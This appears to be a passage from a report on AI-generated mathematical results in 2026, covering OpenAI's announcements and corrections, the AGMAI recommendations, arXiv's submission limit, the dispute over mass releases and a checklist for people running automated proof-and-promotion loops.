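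Most readers would take OpenAI's phrase "no progress for a decade" to mean that human mathematicians were stuck on these problems, which they weren't. OpenAI could have defended it on the technicality that the earlier papers had not settled the main question, but it changed the wording. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

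The critics disagreed about intent. Miller saw a deliberate pattern, but Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the sofic ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". If that is right, the exaggeration arose as it had in October 2025, when someone further from the work retold less carefully what the people closest to it had described. A promoter in an automated loop would also be describing work it had not done itself.

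#### Failures and cost

Critics also wanted to know about the problems Astra had failed to solve. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" in its announcement but didn't say how many attempts it had made. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, confirmed that "we did try other major problems without success", and added that the company hadn't spent much on each.

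A later figure of 500 attempted problems comes from a rumor about "the math streets of SF", which theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on the social network Mathstodon in September. The figure would imply a success rate of 2%, which is plausible for hard problems, but nobody has named a source for it.

OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the cost of each result, but the announcement gives it as the total, an average of about $200 per result. Either figure excludes failed attempts. If the rumor were true and every failure had also cost $200, the search would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 for each result.

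#### What held up

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed serious error in any main result. They did not reconstruct the proofs themselves, the assessments vary in depth, and three chapters had only one assessment each. But all ten results also have Lean proofs with no gaps, which are much stronger evidence of correctness than a favorable report, provided the Lean statements match the published theorems.

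The largest remaining doubt concerns the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about the greatest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for only minor changes, but another wanted a major revision because some passages were too compressed to check. Lean accepted a proof of the theorem, so a gap in the written argument would not mean the theorem is false.

An early audit wrongly reported an error in the chapter on quantum games, where a formula seemed to use the probability of success instead of the probability of failure. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over the symbol marked it as failure, but software had dropped the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original. A loop that feeds papers to an evaluator as extracted text could likewise reject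 a correct formula or accept a wrong one.

Other mathematicians soon used the results. Fournier-Facio, who had complained about the announcement, wrote a paper that uses the same criterion to produce another kind of non-sofic group. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called OpenAI's argument "creative and at the same time elementary" and later extended the work with Gábor Kun. These papers support the construction better than praise would, because writing them required understanding how it works.

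Another follow-up confirmed one of the results by proving a stronger one. OpenAI had shown that a standard problem, finding the point of a lattice (a regular grid of points) closest to a given point, is hard to solve even approximately. Under standard assumptions, its theorem rules out any efficient method that always gets within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the shortest distance in $n$ dimensions. A later paper by Song raises the factor to almost $n^{1/8}$. When $n$ is a million, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. A problem that is too hard to approximate within the larger factor is also too hard within the smaller one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two papers use the same definitions.

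The evidence is less direct for OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which gave an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou, working independently but with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a single counterexample pair. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

### October 2026: 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It released far more results at once than before and disclosed more about how it had obtained them. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the company's own figures of 372 groups of results from roughly 4,000 problems posed to the model.

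The size of the release depends on what one counts. The table uses the shares reported by Leech and colleagues four days later.

| What one counts | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | Not comparable, since a problem can have several |
| Problems with some result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI says it fully solved | About 234 | 6% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

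Headlines tended to use 722, the largest and least informative number. Headline writers could have avoided this by using the company's own figures, but a promoter choosing among the four numbers would obviously prefer the largest.

OpenAI also warned in the introductory file that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors and that the amount of checking varied (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Leech and colleagues noted that by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, though Buzzard later found that some of its Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem.

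#### How the model produced the results

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000.

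These averages also exclude failed attempts. If the model used as much computation on each of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems as on each problem with a result, the average per result would be about 32 hours instead of three, or between $1,000 and $11,000. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the failed attempts ran.

OpenAI said that the most famous result, which excluded zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8, had not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Announcing the typical time next to this result would therefore mislead readers even if both statements were true.

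OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten included the prompts. Outsiders can check the mathematics of the other results, but not how independently the model worked on them.

#### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

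A single error invalidated three papers because the model had built some results on others. The same could happen with a manuscript in the release about whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new manuscripts, and no one had confirmed either by October 10. If, for illustration, each of the three has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole argument is correct is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. An evaluator that reads one paper at a time and trusts its references would miss this added risk.

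By October 10, three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn and 14 repaired, about 2% in total. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and they are right that a paper with a repaired step isn't a false result. But 2% is a minimum for the share with errors, because four days was too short for specialists to read hundreds of technical papers, and an obscure manuscript may have no errors on record only because nobody has read it.

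OpenAI's own review is not a sufficient check. It missed repairable mistakes that OSVerify later found in 11 of the company's preprints, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

Much of the October release is better supported. Lean would reject a proof containing a sign error like the one behind the withdrawals, so the results with complete Lean proofs are correct if their formal statements express the intended claims. The formal statement of the zeta function result is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since confirmed the result.

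### Comparing the overstatements

A better proof checker would have helped with the second answer to First Proof and with the withdrawn manuscripts, but not with the claims that caused the most anger. The papers GPT-5 found in 2025 were correct and so, as far as anyone knows, were the ten results of August 2026. The exaggeration in those cases was about what other people had already done.

| Episode | Kind of overstatement | Who found the gap, and how soon | What survived |
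|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Novelty: published solutions announced as new | Thomas Bloom, within hours | The literature search, which found ten solutions Bloom had missed |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Correctness: one wrong answer among six called likely correct | The organizers and other mathematicians; doubts the same day, a correction in six days | Five answers that OpenAI still thought likely correct |
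| Ten results, August 2026 | Novelty and credit, plus an unstated number of failures | Specialists in the fields concerned, within a week | All ten main results, with no confirmed serious error by September |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Correctness: three invalid manuscripts; in headlines, a count of papers instead of solved problems | OpenAI announced the sign error within a day | All but three manuscripts as of October 10, 14 of them after repairs, though many had not had a careful reading |

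## What people still decide

A model can already make every decision in a loop that searches for proofs and promotes the results, though perhaps not well. But nobody can hold a model responsible for the outcome, so the person or company running the loop has to answer for it when the loop wastes a week of a reader's time, overlooks an earlier paper or announces a theorem it hasn't proved. In 2026 mathematicians and AI companies argued about what those who run such systems owe to everyone else.

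### Problems, statements and budgets

Models can choose problems. Gemini picked the OEIS conjectures for Google DeepMind's agents, and Claude picked Conway's conjecture for Abramov, though Abramov then gave up a month of free time to pursue it. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), by contrast, compares AI tools to high-speed trains, which carry a mathematician further but don't choose the destination.

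A model may select a problem because it is famous, and it has no access to the three years of unpublished work a doctoral student has done on the same question. Different loops can also duplicate each other's work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, expects many researchers to run AI systems on the same problems and pay repeatedly to rediscover the same argument. A public record of attempts would reduce this waste, but only if people record their failures too.

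Some mathematicians think AI companies shouldn't make these attempts at all. The nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI opens *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by asking companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies continue, AGMAI asks them to explain how they chose the problems.

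The loop needs an exact statement of the problem. A model can write one in Lean, but an incorrect translation is often easier to prove than the right one, so someone who knows the field has to compare the Lean statement with the original question. Whoever approves the statement is responsible if its meaning turns out to differ from that question. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommend that subject experts also guide how people build and maintain the libraries that supply Lean's definitions.

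A program can enforce a spending limit, and a model can decide when to give up, although provers tend to quit too early or keep patching the same gap. The larger difficulty is that the computing bill covers only the search. If the budget runs out when the search ends, checking and digesting the proofs is left to volunteers. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), cared about at least 13 of the problems in OpenAI's October release and expected this work to take months for their proofs. If each of the 372 results took a week to read, one specialist would need more than seven years to read them all.

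### Deciding what counts as correct and new

The evaluator can estimate the probability that a proof is correct, but people have to decide what probability is high enough to pass it. If the evaluator only passes or rejects proofs, the threshold depends on how the harm of passing a wrong proof compares with the value of passing a correct one. A company that counts only its own embarrassment might treat the two as equal and publish at 50% confidence. If it also counts the days that strangers will spend looking for the error, the harm might be nine times the value, which would raise the threshold to 90%. A model can calculate the threshold, but it can't independently determine how much weight its owner should give to other people's time. The owner should also decide which results need an expert's reading before an exciting candidate makes it tempting to lower the standard.

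Models are good at searching the literature, as the ten lost Erdős solutions showed. They are less reliable at detecting when a proof uses someone else's idea, because the earlier paper may be about a different theorem. AGMAI therefore asks companies to search the literature for the ideas in each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model produced the ideas independently.

Specialists can sometimes see these connections at once. Roman Sauer, also quoted in Proofs and Prompts, has a favorite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was "stunned" to find the technique, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. A loop can't consult every specialist who might recognize a connection before it publishes, but it can ask one and avoid the word "first" until that person has replied.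 If the loop omits a source, the publisher is responsible for correcting the omission, whether or not the model had encountered the source.

### Who gets credit

Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, imagines someone who picks a problem, sends an AI hundreds of prompts and chooses its best argument. Another mathematician then spends days on the proof, finds a gap, repairs it and checks the references. Trombetti wants separate credit for generating, checking and explaining a result, since turning 50 opaque pages into five clear ones is a real contribution.

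Guo would give people no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have done, even if they did it by hand. They would mainly get credit for choosing the problem, finding a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the mathematics. This would stop people from claiming a machine's work as their own, but the tools improve so quickly that the same contribution could deserve credit in August and none in December. It might also discourage careful checking, which is the work a proof-and-promotion loop needs most from people. Trombetti's separate records seem more practical because they don't require anyone to guess what a model could have done.

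Models can draft such a record, but they can't take responsibility for it. In August 2026 OpenAI wanted its ten results attributed to Astra, while its staff accepted responsibility for them. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a private message from one of the writers of the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that followed a 2025 workshop. The writer called it "very clever and extremely political" to take "all responsibility and no credit". Wilton objected that the lack of named authors in the October release implied that mathematics was no longer a human endeavor.

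Both complaints have some merit, but adding human authors who did not find the argument would also be misleading. A paper can name the model as the source of the proof and name a person who is responsible for it and who must be available to answer questions.

Credit also affects whether anyone will check the proofs. A young mathematician has little reason to spend a month repairing a company's proof if hiring committees count only new theorems. The report from Harvard CMSA calls for universities to change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and to recognize people who take part in large collaborations.

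### Announcements and corrections

A promoter can write an announcement in seconds, and the timing alone can cause trouble. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* criticizes companies for publicizing results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them. The declaration says this often overstates the importance of the tools and undervalues the human work behind them. A person should therefore decide what an announcement contains and when it goes out, and the company whose name is on it is responsible for both.

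Models can find and repair errors, but a repaired proof may establish a weaker theorem, and people who read the old version may not hear about the new one. Somebody has to receive error reports, decide whether a repair is enough, and withdraw the result if it isn't. If nobody has that job, a loop can keep promoting a theorem after a reader has refuted it.

### What the advisory group asked for

AGMAI began after OpenAI approached some of its future members about setting up an external advisory board. They formed an independent group instead and invited the others. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members are unpaid and that only the nine of them take part in the group's discussions. AGMAI advises any AI company that wants its advice but, according to its website, can't make a company's decisions or take responsibility for them.

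At the time, OpenAI had many unreleased results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on September 21 that a model in training since August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations on September 29. It says a clear plurality of respondents supported them, which could still be fewer than half.

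The recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who does should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should do much more. The table compares the main recommendations with OpenAI's release a week later.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Not followed. OpenAI said it was important to continue. |
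| Release significant results as soon as possible | Followed, about two weeks after the announcement |
| Cite the sources of ideas and write readable proofs | Uneven. OpenAI promised improvements in future releases. |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Not followed. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions, and was looking at alternatives. |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Partly followed, with reasoning summaries for 10 results and an average computing time |
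| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Partly followed, with complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Report failures and how the problems were chosen | Partly followed. OpenAI published the number of attempts, but its announcement did not explain the choice. |
| Pay for work on human understanding, and let independent nonprofits distribute the money | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to come. |

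The two requests that OpenAI clearly didn't follow would have reduced its control over which problems it tries and where the results appear. Its failure to write better papers is easier to excuse, because AGMAI wanted the results out quickly but also wanted thorough citations and friendly introductions, which are hard to produce for hundreds of manuscripts in a week. Speed matters because mathematicians could otherwise spend months on problems that a company has already solved. A company could avoid much of this conflict between speed and quality by preparing each paper as its model finishes the proof.

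AGMAI also discusses access to the models. According to Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the recommendations, one of its points is that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equitable access. OpenAI said it was working to release the model behind the October results responsibly.

### Journals, a public forum and a limit on preprints

At the startup Axiom Math, people turn machine-checked proofs into ordinary papers, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* describes. Researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and searches for a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Human mathematicians then write an article to go with the formal proof. By about the end of May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers produced this way, and more were under review.

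Axiom has people do the work that Lean can't. The mathematician who writes the article has to work out what the formal theorem means and how it relates to earlier work, which gives Axiom another chance to catch a misformalization or a missing source. Journal referees then provide an outside check. But each article takes skilled work to write, so this method can't keep up with a model that produces hundreds of results at once.

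On ProofForum, a website Trombetti developed with friends and colleagues, mathematicians can examine AI-generated proofs after they are published. They can point out gaps or earlier solutions, suggest repairs, simplify arguments and eventually certify that a proof seems correct. Trombetti has posted purported solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups, without checking every detail.

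Listing proofs on ProofForum could waste readers' time just as a mass release does, but visitors know what they are getting and can choose a proof that interests them. Any error they find also becomes part of a public record. The system still depends on enough specialists taking part, and Trombetti gives no figures on how many proofs they have checked. A promoter should not treat a listing there as an endorsement.

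Since October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Avasthi (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody can have more than three active submissions at a time.

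The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the rule applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting. A proof-and-promotion loop with enough human partners could do the same.

So far the limit hasn't visibly slowed the growth in submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, roughly 4% more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was just under 3%. One month is too little to judge the policy, and the total might have risen further without it.

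Avasthi objects that arXiv's submission limit ties the amount of science on record to how much time volunteer moderators have. That is true, and a simple count also treats three careful papers more harshly than two bad ones. But moderators' time is limited with or without a rule, and so is readers' time. A better filter would consider how each paper was checked, but arXiv would need new tools for that.

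arXiv's limit of two papers a month per person also makes AGMAI's advice harder to follow. One person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Companies can't reasonably use an independent repository for large releases until one agrees to accept them.

### The dispute over mass release

OpenAI's October release intensified these disagreements. The next day, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics told the company, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request, called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

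The Association for Human Mathematics listed 808 people on its *Members* page in early October. All of them had promised not to work for commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts, and 532 had also promised not to use AI models in their research.

Wilton argued against the release in more detail. He said that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. In his view, a company that solves many of them at once takes these away before anyone can prepare. Henry Bradford worried about what would still persuade young people to put in the years of effort it takes to become a mathematician.

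Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its model failed. That was only partly right, because OpenAI had published the number of problems it attempted.

Others were mainly amazed. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. These were first reactions sent to a blog, and the people who sent them may not represent mathematicians in general.

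The computer scientist Scott Aaronson welcomed the results and criticized the association. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he compared the association's complaint to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those identities. He argued that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had similar models. He also saw no argument that restraint would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers.

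Aaronson is right that nobody owns an open problem, and the line about who asked for the work is the weakest part of the association's statement. But the association did appeal to the public interest by arguing that the norms OpenAI ignored keep mathematics trustworthy. A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on anyone owning problems, is that a company that publishes hundreds of hard-to-read proofs gets the publicity immediately, while other people do most of the work of understanding them. AGMAI makes a similar point in warning companies against using mathematical results as marketing.

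Aaronson agrees with part of this. He wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, and gives an example of the burden on readers. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards the unique games conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Many of its citations seemed irrelevant, and she had to ask Astra to piece together a key claim from different parts of the text.

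Yet Moshkovitz also thought there was a lot to learn from the proof, and suspected that a more natural one might exist. So after the release settled whether the conjecture was true, mathematicians still had to find out why.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Association for Human Mathematics returned to the question of responsibility. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The last objection was mostly answered within a day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their joint statement also showed that people can take responsibility for checking a proof without understanding all of it. Explaining the argument was still a separate job, which Anthropic's announcement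 did not oblige anyone to do.

### A checklist for running a loop

Anyone planning to run a proof-and-promotion loop should settle the following before it starts:

1. **Problems:** Record how you chose them, and find out whether anyone is already working on them.
2. **Statement:** Have someone who knows the field compare each formal statement, including its definitions, with the original question.
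3. **Budget:** Set aside time or money for people to read the results, and include failed attempts when you report the cost.
4. **Threshold:** Fix the standard for a pass in advance, counting readers' wasted time as part of the cost of a false proof.
5. **Novelty:** Search for the ideas in the proof as well as the theorem, and ask a specialist before calling anything new.
6. **Credit:** List who or what chose the problem, found the argument, checked it and explained it, and name a person who will answer for it.
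7. **Announcement:** Have that person approve the text, which should include the theorem's conditions and the number of problems the loop failed to solve.
8. **Corrections:** Use a repository that accepts comments and keeps old versions, and give someone the authority to withdraw a result and stop its promotion.
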